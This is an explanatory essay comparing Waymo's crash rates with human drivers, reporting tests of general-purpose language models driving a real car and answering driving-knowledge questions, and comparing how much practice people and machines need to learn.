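The IIHS and Waymo figures for human drivers nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. Most of the difference is probably due to the area covered, since the IIHS figure is for the whole urbanised region, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its taxis use. Waymo's weighting is better suited to comparing drivers on those streets, but the 90% reduction it reports in San Francisco depends heavily on it. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower than the IIHS figure, with no correction to either.

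The IIHS finding for San Francisco may be biased in the opposite direction, against Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues warn that some Californian police forces report only some of their damage-only crashes to the state, or none. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53% of all human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower reporting threshold explains some of the gap, but Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and a share of 43%. If minor crashes are missing from the San Francisco records, human drivers there look safer than they are, and the 35% reduction is too small. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in the IIHS data is 76% below that of human drivers in the city.

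### Average, attentive or better equipped

All these comparisons use the average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, as IIHS president David Harkey points out in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Some critics think this makes the test too easy, a complaint Streetsblog makes in the title of *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026).

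Waymo defends the average as a benchmark by arguing that it answers the most basic question about a new vehicle technology, which is how the number of crashes changes when the technology replaces the driving people do now. Researchers evaluated seat belts and airbags in much the same way. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober friend wants to know which of the two is safer. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, and describe the choice as between how people actually drive and how well a person could drive.

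When Waymo tests how its software avoids collisions, it uses an imaginary attentive driver, which it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It does not publish a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Waymo's injury crash rate across its five cities is 0.67 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. To match Waymo, attentive drivers would need less than a fifth of the average human rate, or about a quarter without the correction for unreported crashes. Good drivers may well achieve a large part of that reduction, but they can't avoid every collision that someone else causes. The data don't rule out an attentive driver with a record as good as Waymo's, though that driver would have to be very good.

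A comparison of Waymo's taxis with all cars partly measures the age of the cars, because many people drive old vehicles without automatic emergency braking. Waymo says this feature roughly halves the number of times a car runs into the one in front. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of car age with insurance claims over 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports their finding that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer.

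Those percentages imply that people in the newest cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so modern equipment helps but explains little of Waymo's lead. Claims are also a useful measure because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

The crash rates given so far ignore fault, so they count a crash against a stationary taxi that is hit from behind. In the IIHS study, the researchers judged that the taxi was the main cause of five of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, and possibly of another five. The share must be much higher for people, since most crashes involve two drivers and usually at least one of them is to blame.

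The types of crash also suggest that a car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end injury crashes are down 48%, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of the company's injury crashes.

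### The driving that the comparison leaves out

None of the five cities Waymo chose gets much snow. The human benchmark comes from the same cities, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in Minneapolis in January. A Level 4 system drives itself only under the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain, so its crash record may not hold outside them.

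The comparisons also leave out freeways. Waymo's taxis did not use them during the IIHS study, and the company's safety page still excludes them because Waymo has few freeway miles. In the four cities IIHS studied, 22% of the crashes people reported happened on interstates and freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives human crash rates for freeways, by severity and type, so that future comparisons can include them.

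Even with freeways excluded, people and Waymo's taxis drive in different conditions. In the IIHS data, at least 37% of the human crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour or more, compared with 6% of Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The institute could not calculate separate crash rates for slow and fast streets, because nobody publishes the miles that people or Waymo's taxis drive on each. Crashes on fast roads cause worse injuries, so some of Waymo's advantage in serious crashes may come from driving on slower streets. Weighting by location should correct for part of this, but not all of it.

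Comparisons with human drivers may understate Waymo's safety because they don't account for time of day. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If its taxis do more of their driving at night, when people crash more often, a human crash rate averaged over the whole day is too low a benchmark. Waymo says it cannot adjust for this because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

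A different kind of objection is that the taxis are often empty, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved a taxi with nobody on board. Of those 31, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes in which the taxi had passengers.

This inflates Waymo's lead in injury crashes but explains only part of it. If the empty taxis had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. That is about 0.58 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 1.49. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off is 82% lower than the human rate, and that comparison doesn't rely on a correction for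 unreported crashes.

The advice that Waymo's cars can request from remote workers is harder to assess. Waymo says an outside audit found the arrangement consistent with industry practice. The help hardly matters for judging road safety, since passengers benefit from the whole system. But it does matter for comparing the cars' abilities with those of human drivers, who can phone a friend about a blocked road but rarely do. The crash rate reflects the car and its helpers together, and Waymo's safety data do not show how often the cars request advice or how many crashes it prevents.

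### Deaths and the risk to other people

Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, has long been sceptical of claims that robotaxis save lives. He argues that the cars have not driven far enough for anyone to know. He also argues that even a proven reduction in the average crash rate would not be enough, because a car might still drive negligently, or shift risk onto pedestrians and others who never chose to ride in it.

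The data support him on deaths. In the four IIHS cities, people were in about one fatal crash for every 45 million miles on surface streets. At that rate, average drivers would be in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two, that would be a two-thirds reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Waymo accepts the point and reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries, where the 95% reduction is statistically clear.

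It will soon be possible to compare fatal crash rates. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, and it drove about 50 million more in the following three months, as many as the entire IIHS study covered. To prepare for the comparison, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated human fatal crash rates for the 50 largest American urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*.

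Waymo cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence of safer driving, but Waymo built the simulation, and reconstructing human crashes leaves out mistakes that software might make and people would not.

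Waymo's cars do not appear to protect their passengers at the expense of people outside. Waymo's figures show 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93, and 9 that injured a cyclist, against an expected 65. The IIHS study found too few such crashes to confirm this, with one reportable crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists. Its cyclist crash rate was slightly above the human one, but with only three crashes the true rate could be anything from about 40% of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

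A low average crash rate does not show whether a car was negligent in a particular case, just as a driver with a clean record can still be at fault. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the company's crash rate elsewhere does not settle whether that car drove properly. Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a service "safe", and Waymo uses a separate internal process to decide whether a new version of its software is ready for the road.

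### Cruise, Tesla and the missing mileage

These results are for Waymo's driverless cars. The clearest evidence that other companies' cars may not do as well comes from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared both companies' cars with human drivers, including Uber drivers in the same city, who are a good comparison because they do the same work on the same streets. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less, so the findings were tentative.

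Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both companies ran Level 4 cars in the same city, which confirms that a car's SAE level is a poor guide to how well it drives.

Tesla's case is less clear. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, and at first had an employee supervise from the passenger seat. Calculating its crash rate would require a reliable count of the miles its cars drive with no supervisor on board. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo reports its driverless miles voluntarily. Crash counts alone are not enough, because they rise with the size of the fleet as well as with bad driving. Until Tesla or the regulator publishes the mileage, nobody outside the company can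 tell whether its cars drive better or worse than people.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because mileage data is missing. Using the crashes that every company must report, it checks whether, for example, collisions while turning make up a larger share for driverless cars than for people. This can show what a system is bad at, but not how often it crashes, since a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type as people would have the same mix as human drivers.

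Waymo's record is long enough to show that, on surface streets in the cities where it operates, its cars have injury crashes less than half as often as the average human driver. This holds in nearly every version of the comparison, and the rate is probably about a fifth of the human one. An early analysis cited in the same paper found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the company's figure after 271 million is 82%, so the advantage has held up as the service has grown. These results cover only performance, and they don't extend to general-purpose models driving a car.

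## Can a general-purpose language model drive a car?

In most countries, learner drivers must pass a written test on the rules of the road and a practical test in a car. Researchers have given general-purpose language models both kinds of test, and the better models would pass the written one. In a real car, only one of four models tested in September 2026 finished a short course marked with cones, and it averaged well below walking pace.

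### The written test

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) presents DriveQA, a benchmark based on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 American states and Washington, DC. It has about 26,000 text-only multiple-choice questions on subjects such as parking, speed limits and right of way, and another 448,000 about pictures of road signs and junctions. Most of the pictures come from a driving simulator, to which the team added 220 types of American sign.

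GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 92% of the written questions right when software looked up relevant handbook passages for each question and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Many American states set their pass mark at around 80%, so it would pass comfortably. The model did worse on speed and distance limits, where the answer is usually a number (77%), and on a deliberately difficult set of 1,249 questions (79%).

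GPT-4o also wrote the questions from the handbooks, and people then checked them and removed the ambiguous ones. Questions a model wrote may be easier for it than an examiner's. Wei and colleagues also report no human scores for comparison. They state that trained people can reach 100%, but many real candidates fail.

GPT-4o had much more trouble with pictures, though it got about 94% of the sign questions right. When the picture showed several cars at a junction and the question was about right of way, it scored between 51% and 60%, depending on the type of junction and the camera angle, where guessing would give 25%. It had scored 97% on the written questions about junctions. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap is so wide that GPT-4o's knowledge of the rules can hardly be the problem. More likely, it could not work out from the picture where each car was.

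Training on DriveQA's own questions raised the score of Mini-InternVL, a small open model, from 26% to 74% on crossroads seen from the driver's position, where GPT-4o scored 51%. But a score achieved after such training no longer shows what a general-purpose model can do. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably score higher without this training than these did.

The British driving theory test has a multiple-choice part and a second part in which candidates watch video clips and respond as a hazard develops. In one trial, GPT-4o scored 88% on British multiple-choice questions, enough to pass, but no model passed the hazard clips.

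### Questions about recorded drives

Researchers also ask models about recordings of real drives, for example whether the car ahead is turning or what the driver should do next. These tests can be easier than they look. In DriveLM, a widely used set of such questions, most of the vehicles are going straight. A model trained on it scored over 90% even when researchers blanked out its visual input.

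Another kind of open-loop test has the model plan a path and measures the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the self-driving research group KE:SAI, explains why this can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the human drove at 10 metres per second. A plan that stays in the lane at 8 metres per second is 2, 4 and 6 metres behind after one, two and three seconds, an average error of 4 metres. A plan that keeps up with the human but drifts sideways by a metre every second has an average error of only 2 metres, although it may leave the road.

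Wei and colleagues used this kind of score to test whether knowing the rules improves driving. Training on DriveQA cut one model's average error on recorded drives from 3.06 to 2.71 metres and a second model's from 2.98 to 2.91. These gains are small, and the measure itself is doubtful. On another dataset, training on DriveQA alone made the first model worse at choosing the right driving action. DriveQA helped only when combined with training on that dataset's own scenes.

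Driving researchers have been moving away from such scores. KE:SAI's earlier benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates a planned path for a few seconds and scores its safety, comfort and progress, so a plan that leaves the road loses marks. In 2026 the group joined the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab to run a closed-loop contest between systems built to drive, using a photorealistic simulator.

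### Four models and a Toyota Corolla

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), the car-park test introduced earlier, has a language model control a real car. The test used a 2022 Toyota Corolla fitted with a comma four, a windscreen-mounted computer that has cameras and can operate the steering, accelerator and brakes of many ordinary cars. The comma four runs openpilot, an open-source program that normally uses its own model to drive. For the test, openpilot only carried out the commands that the language model sent.

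Each model had three tools, which let it look at the road, set the car moving and brake immediately. A driving command set the steering as a percentage of the maximum, a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second (about 13 km/h) and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. A new command immediately replaced the old one. If a command ended before a new one arrived, the car braked and waited.

The course was 127 metres long and ran up one aisle of an empty car park, across, and back down another, with one left turn and two right turns. It ended in a parking area marked with blue cones. A team member sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake and stopped the car when it left the course or was about to hit something. The team then sent the model a standard prompt asking it to reflect on what had gone wrong, and let it try again in the same conversation, up to three attempts in all.

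Progress is how far the car got along the centre line of the course while staying within 4 metres of it, as a share of the line's length.

| Model | Application | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Typical wait before a driving command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
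| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

The last column gives the median time between a model's previous tool call and its next driving command. Quick responses did not guarantee a good result. Sol responded nearly as quickly as Astra but never got past the first corner. Fable came second, although it was the slowest of the four to respond.

Astra reached the blue cones on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, and then stopped the car itself. The official time, measured until the operator disengaged the system, is 5 minutes and 22 seconds. The Czech car magazine Auto.cz puts the average speed at about 1.5 km/h, including the pauses, in its report *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*. The run cost $7.74 at list prices, according to Ramabadran and colleagues' leaderboard.

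### Why the other attempts failed

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, within about 15 metres of the start. The lane there ran along a diagonal line of cones, and the models kept steering to the wrong side of the line, though both edges of the lane were visible in the images. In its written explanations, Sol took green cones to mark the left edge and red cones the right, but the colours meant nothing. Grok drove straight into the cones on its first attempt and afterwards wrote that the car was wider than the camera made it look, which the instructions had warned about.

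The two best failed attempts, Astra's first and Fable's third, got past this corner but went wrong at the same right turn further on. Astra had straightened the wheel and sped up to 1.5 metres per second before the turn. Its last command was full right steering, but by then it had too little room to turn. Fable commanded only 30% steering, far too little for that bend, and the operator braked with the car pointing at a planted island.

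Old images made such mistakes worse. A person in the driver's seat would have watched the cones continuously, but with Astra driving, the car typically travelled about 4 metres, nearly its own length, between when a camera captured the last image Astra received and when the car accepted its next command. On Grok's second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 metres in the 17 seconds between the last image and the final command.

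Stopping to wait for the next command avoids this problem but makes the steering slower to respond. The Corolla's power steering turned the wheel only once the car was rolling, so a change of steering typically took 4.0 seconds from a standstill and 1.9 seconds on the move. Fable always let its commands run out before sending the next, so it had to begin its turns from rest. On its second attempt, the car was moving for just 15% of the time.

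### Correct diagnoses that changed nothing

The models' explanations of their failures were mostly accurate. Whether the next attempt went any better depended on whether the commands changed too.

After its second attempt, Sol correctly identified its mistake about the colours. Its plan for the third was to ignore the colours and follow the continuous line of cones as its left boundary, but it then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and ended up in the same place as before. Grok's second reflection included the sensible advice to overlap commands so that the car would never have to stop and start again, but in the next attempt all its commands came too late to overlap.

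In its first reflection, Astra proposed shorter movements at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends and islands. On the second attempt, it kept every commanded speed in that range and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13. It set the steering to maximum in 20 of its 24 driving commands, according to Auto.cz. Fable improved by reading the cones correctly. On its third attempt, it kept the diagonal line on its left, sent four commands for full left steering and got through the corner that had stopped it twice.

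Ramabadran and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, and note that other researchers have found it when language models play games. An exam would largely miss this gap, because Sol and Grok would have earned good marks if their reflections on why the car left the course had been graded as essay answers.

Astra and Fable improved while repeating one course from one starting position, so some of their improvement came from learning where the lane went rather than learning to drive. Testing them in a second car park would show how much came from driving skill.

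### What eleven attempts can show

Each model had only one conversation, and the attempts within it were not independent. A model that could finish the course in three conversations out of ten would still fail in a single conversation seven times out of ten. The results are therefore much better evidence that Astra can do the task than that Sol or Grok cannot. All four models ran at a medium reasoning setting. More reasoning might have produced better plans, but the car would have kept moving during the extra delay.

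The progress figure is also sensitive to its definition. Astra's first attempt swung up to 5.4 metres wide before recovering, and with a limit of 3 metres instead of 4, it would have scored 17% rather than 49%. The models rank the same for any limit between 4 and 6 metres.

The car was harder to drive than a normal Corolla. A request for 100% steering was meant to turn the wheel 180 degrees but typically turned it about 130, which gave a turning radius of roughly 16 metres. A person who turns the wheel fully can manage a radius about a third as large. Some failed attempts might have recovered with normal steering. The car could also overshoot the requested speed when starting from rest. On Sol's third attempt, a request for 1 metre per second produced 2.8.

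The instructions contained a misleading number as well. They told the models that a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 metre per second takes about 60 seconds. A quarter of a circle with a radius of 16 metres is

(π / 2) × 16 ≈ 25 metres

long, so the turn really takes about 25 seconds. The team had taken the longer time from a single calibration run. After its second attempt, Fable wrote that the car had rotated far more than it expected, and it planned to use 30% steering by default. That is the setting it chose at the bend where its third attempt ended. All four models received the same instructions, so the comparison between them is still fair, but some of the distance between the models and a human driver may be the fault of the instructions.

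The test also cannot separate a model's performance from the effects of the application it runs in. Each model ran in a coding application made by its developer or another company, with its own hidden instructions and delays. However, Astra and Sol both ran in Codex with the same tools and prompts, so the application is unlikely to explain the difference between 100% and 6%.

The design of the tools probably mattered more. In earlier versions the models had to draw a route, for instance as a list of points in metres, and the models judged distances poorly. In one trial the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software rejected a good turn because the car was no longer near the turn's starting point. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the same dependence on tools in robotics. Models mostly fail to control robots joint by joint but can often direct them through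 a controller that already handles movement. During development, whether a model would drive at all depended on how the team framed the task, so a refusal can easily be mistaken for an inability.

Ramabadran and colleagues conclude that the models are "still far from human-level" at driving. They compare the models with a sixteen-year-old who, they estimate, could finish the course in well under a minute, but they report no timed run by a person. The estimate is plausible for someone at the wheel, since 127 metres at the test's top speed takes 36 seconds. It is less plausible for a person working as the models did, from a series of still images, with a form for entering steering percentages and a car that turns in a 16-metre radius. The team's software already includes a page from which an operator can control the car, so a human baseline under those conditions would be easy to collect.

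I expect people would beat Astra easily even then, though perhaps not by a factor of five. Most people would see at once which side of the cones to drive on, which is where most of Astra's attempts failed.

DrivingBench is also a narrow test of driving. The car park was empty, so the models never had to give way, read a sign or predict what a pedestrian would do. DriveQA covers the rules on signs and giving way but doesn't involve driving. A model could do well on both and still be unable to apply the rules at 50 km/h.

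### Models trained to drive

Several companies and universities have trained language models to drive. Most start from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In 2024 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-2, which learned from driving data to produce both language and driving actions, and tested it on public roads. LMDrive, from the same year, is a language model trained to drive in a simulator, where its actions change what it sees next.

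DriveVLM uses a vision-language model, trained further on driving, to make decisions and sketch a rough path, which a conventional planning program then refines. In Talk2Drive, the language model has a smaller role. It turns a passenger's spoken requests into settings for an existing self-driving system, which does all the driving.

These arrangements exist partly because language models respond slowly. On its successful run, Astra processed a view of the road about once every ten seconds. Openpilot's driving model, according to Auto.cz, is designed to run 20 times a second, or about 200 times in the same interval. A language model that needs several seconds to reply can still help decide whether to overtake a parked lorry if a faster system keeps the car in its lane.

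LINGO-2 has driven on public roads and Astra has not, but LINGO-2 learned to drive from data its developers chose for that purpose. It belongs with specialised driving systems such as Waymo's, whose record led Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) to treat autonomous vehicles as an exception to its finding that robots struggle in unstructured environments. DrivingBench comes closer to testing whether a model that can pass the bar exam can also drive. However, Ramabadran and colleagues can say only that the models have "likely" had no driving-specific training, because the models' developers do not publish their training data.

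Other researchers have used simulators to test models that were not trained to drive. Bench2Drive-VL (2026) tests small general-purpose vision-language models in simulated closed-loop driving, without the risk or cost of a real car. Simulated tests are much easier to repeat than DrivingBench and could provide the many trials it lacks, but their physics and scenery are simpler.

Auto.cz suggests that the general abilities of large models may become one layer of a system that engineers design for driving, as they already are in Talk2Drive. A good safety record for such a car would reflect the whole system, so measuring how much of the driving the language model could do alone would require a separate test with the specialised layers switched off.

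## How much practice do people and machines need to drive?

LeCun usually says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, well below the official estimates. British learners don't have to complete a minimum number of hours before taking the test. *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on changing this, cites studies in which new drivers reported an average of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and another 13 to 20 hours practising with family or friends, or 50 to 72 hours in total. The studies date from 2008 to 2014 and rely on the memories of people who had passed, and the department warns that individuals probably vary a lot.

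The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the British driving test, used to publish its own average. The insurer Collingwood's *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need* reports it as 45 hours of lessons plus 22 hours of private practice, a total of 67. DVSA's *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period* explains that the agency has since removed the average from its campaign website because of the consultation. It now tells learners that the hours they need depend on how quickly they learn.

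In November 2021, 47 US states and the District of Columbia required teenagers to complete a minimum number of supervised driving hours, and about half of them required 50, according to *GDL Supervised Hours*, a page by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Maine requires 70, the most of any state in IIHS's *Graduated licensing calculator*. Even in 2011, LeCun's 20 hours would have satisfied the rules in only a few states, as NHTSA counted two that required 20 and five that set no minimum.

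These minimums are policy choices and are weak evidence of how much practice people need. Researchers have found no relationship between how many hours a state requires and young drivers' involvement in fatal crashes. One reason may be that many families don't know the rule. In interviews in five states, only 32% of parents could give the correct number.

Twenty hours of practice is still a reasonable figure for learning to control a car, though probably not for passing a British driving test. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016), a review of research on learner drivers, reports that most beginners can steer, brake, turn and keep to their lane reasonably well after about 6 hours.

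### How safe is a new driver?

Passing the test doesn't make a beginner as safe as an experienced driver. Researchers led by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) put cameras and monitoring software in the cars of 90 teenagers and followed them from learner's permit to full licence. NIH's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018) reports that the teenagers had crashes and near misses about as often as adults while driving with permits. Their rate was eight times as high in the first three months after getting a licence as in the three months before.

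The crash rate during the permit period is low partly because of the supervisor. Parents and instructors decide where and in what weather the learner drives, and Simons-Morton and Ehsani note that a supervisor's presence can hide weaknesses in the learner's judgement. Tesla's supervised miles have the same problem, because the person behind the wheel prevents some of the crashes the software would have had.

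Crash risk falls with experience, quickly at first. Using crash records from North Carolina, the AAA Foundation's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* found that teenagers were 50% more likely to crash in their first month with a licence than after a year, and nearly twice as likely as after two years. Walshe, Romer and colleagues say in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (2025) that crash risk typically falls to adult levels after 18 months to two years. According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, new drivers learn most in their first six months and first 1,000 miles of driving alone. At 20 mph, 1,000 miles takes 50 hours, almost as long as many learners spend preparing for the test.

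In Britain in 2024, 127 car drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured for every billion miles that the age group drove, compared with 24 among drivers aged 56 to 60. Some of those young drivers had been driving for seven years, and age explains part of the difference, but not all of it. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, people who got their licence at 18 had 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year, compared with 130 for those who got it at 16.

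These findings allow a rough estimate of how much practice it takes to drive as safely as an ordinary adult. A new driver who covers 5,000 miles a year will have driven 7,500 to 10,000 miles after 18 months to two years. At 20 mph that takes 375 to 500 hours, so with 67 hours of learning the total is around 500. The annual mileage is an assumption, and the true total could easily be half or twice as large, but even half of it would be many times LeCun's 20 hours.

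### How many times more practice do machines get?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. According to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about how efficiently machines learn, Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its driver-assistance software, which a person must supervise.

At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, which is plausible for a taxi in city traffic, Waymo's miles come to 13.6 million hours and Tesla's to 500 million. The table compares these with four possible amounts of human practice. The last is every waking hour of a childhood, at 16 hours a day for 16 years, or about 93,000 hours.

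| Human experience counted | Hours | Waymo's hours are larger by | Tesla's hours are larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figure | 20 | 680,000 times | 25 million times |
| DVSA's former average before the test | 67 | 200,000 times | 7.5 million times |
| Until crash risk reaches adult levels (rough estimate) | 500 | 27,000 times | 1 million times |
| All waking hours up to age 16 | 93,000 | 145 times | 5,400 times |

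Tesla's miles include a lot of motorway driving, so 20 mph is probably too low an average speed for them. At 40 mph, every number in the Tesla column would halve. The choice of what counts as human experience matters far more, because it changes the ratio by a factor of more than 4,000.

The last row is the most favorable to the machines because it counts even the hours a child spends eating lunch or doing homework as preparation for driving. Both companies' cars still have far more hours than the teenager.

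The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a stronger claim in June 2026. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says Waymo and Tesla needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data (1,000 to 10,000 times as much) than a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. He does not show the calculation. Under the table's assumptions, that range is 1.9 billion to 19 billion miles. Tesla's 10 billion miles fall within it, but Waymo's 271 million are only about a seventh of the minimum.

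An earlier version of the comparison leaves out childhood. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) compares a teenager's "less than 100 hours" with the millions of hours that Waymo's cars had driven, and concludes that teenagers learn 10,000 times faster. Applied to Waymo's mileage in June 2026, the same method gives 136,000 times. By this method, Waymo's software appears to learn more slowly every time a car carries another passenger, which can't be right.

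### Why miles are a poor measure of training

A company's total mileage can be much larger than the mileage its cars needed to learn to drive. Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers was about as large after 7.1 million driverless miles as after 271 million. Most of those miles therefore came after the cars had reached roughly their present level of safety, although some probably helped the company expand to new cities.

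At 20 mph, driving 7.1 million miles takes 355,000 hours, or about four childhoods. This is similar to LeCun's estimate that programs which imitate human drivers train on hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. But Waymo's software had more practice than this, since the figure leaves out the miles driven with an employee behind the wheel and everything the software learned in simulation.

Counting simulated driving could greatly increase the total. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo trains its software on billions of simulated miles, using a program that generates artificial camera images and lidar readings (laser distance measurements). Even two billion such miles would take 100 million hours at 20 mph, or more than 1,000 childhoods, which would put Waymo within Patel's range after all.

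Whether simulated miles should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants to know how many real miles its cars must drive before they are safe can leave them out, because they use only computing time and put nobody at risk. Byrnes thinks they matter when we compare machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and similar games by playing against itself 40 million times. Even if it had needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", he says, he would still want to know about the 40 million. This seems right for LeCun's argument, which is about how much experience a learner needs, because a teenager does not mentally rehearse a billion miles before the driving test.

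Ten billion miles could also be too low or too high as a measure of how much driving Tesla's software learned from. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla trains the software in a simulator built from its fleet's video, so one real mile could provide material for many simulated ones. But most miles are uneventful, and a company has little reason to train on every recording of an empty road.

How much people learn in an hour of driving also varies. Simons-Morton and Ehsani distinguish repetition from deliberate practice, in which a learner gets feedback on mistakes, and argue that feedback does the most to improve performance. A learner on a quiet road with a silent parent may gain little in an hour. The hours in the table also contain different amounts of information, because a robotaxi records its surroundings with many sensors at once, while a person looks in one direction at a time.

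Waymo's 13.6 million hours equal the learning time of about 200,000 British drivers at 67 hours each. Each person has to start from the beginning, but a new Waymo car can use the software the others already have. Patel similarly argues that companies can afford to train language models very inefficiently because they spread the cost over billions of uses. The ratios in the table are therefore a poor guide to whether driverless cars are worth building, even if they are good evidence that machines learn differently from people.

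### Words, tokens and what a child sees

Patel makes a similar calculation for language. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million words by adulthood. The most capable language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference "close to a million fold".

A million is at the top of Patel's range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times a person's 200 million words, and a million times would take 200 trillion. The LessWrong post lists developers' published figures for several models, from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, or about 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the real ratios are slightly smaller.

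Counted this way, the gap in practice is much larger for language than for driving. A model reads tens or hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a person does while growing up, whereas Waymo's cars have driven for 145 times as many hours as a teenager has been awake, and Tesla's for 5,400 times as many. Yet in LeCun's contrast, language is where machines do well. A huge ratio is evidence of inefficient learning, but it doesn't show that the machine will perform badly. The model's reading also prepared it for thousands of tasks, whereas the cars' practice prepared them only for driving.

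LeCun also counts what children see, so he draws a different conclusion from the amount of text. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours "has seen as much data as the biggest LLM", according to Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. He was arguing that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

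The LessWrong post reconstructs an earlier version of this estimate from slides for a lecture LeCun gave at Harvard in 2024. He assumed the two optic nerves together have 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 million bytes a second. Over 16,000 hours, the child's eyes would send the brain about 1,150 terabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for a text collection of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each.

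The post then corrects several of these numbers. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes (80 bits). The two eyes see much of the same scene, so together they provide perhaps 1.2 times as much information as one eye, not twice as much. The largest published text collections have grown to 40 trillion tokens. The post applies these corrections to a 12-year-old, and the table below applies them to LeCun's four-year-old.

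| By age four | LeCun's 2024 figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Data from both eyes, per second | 20 million bytes | 1.5 million bytes |
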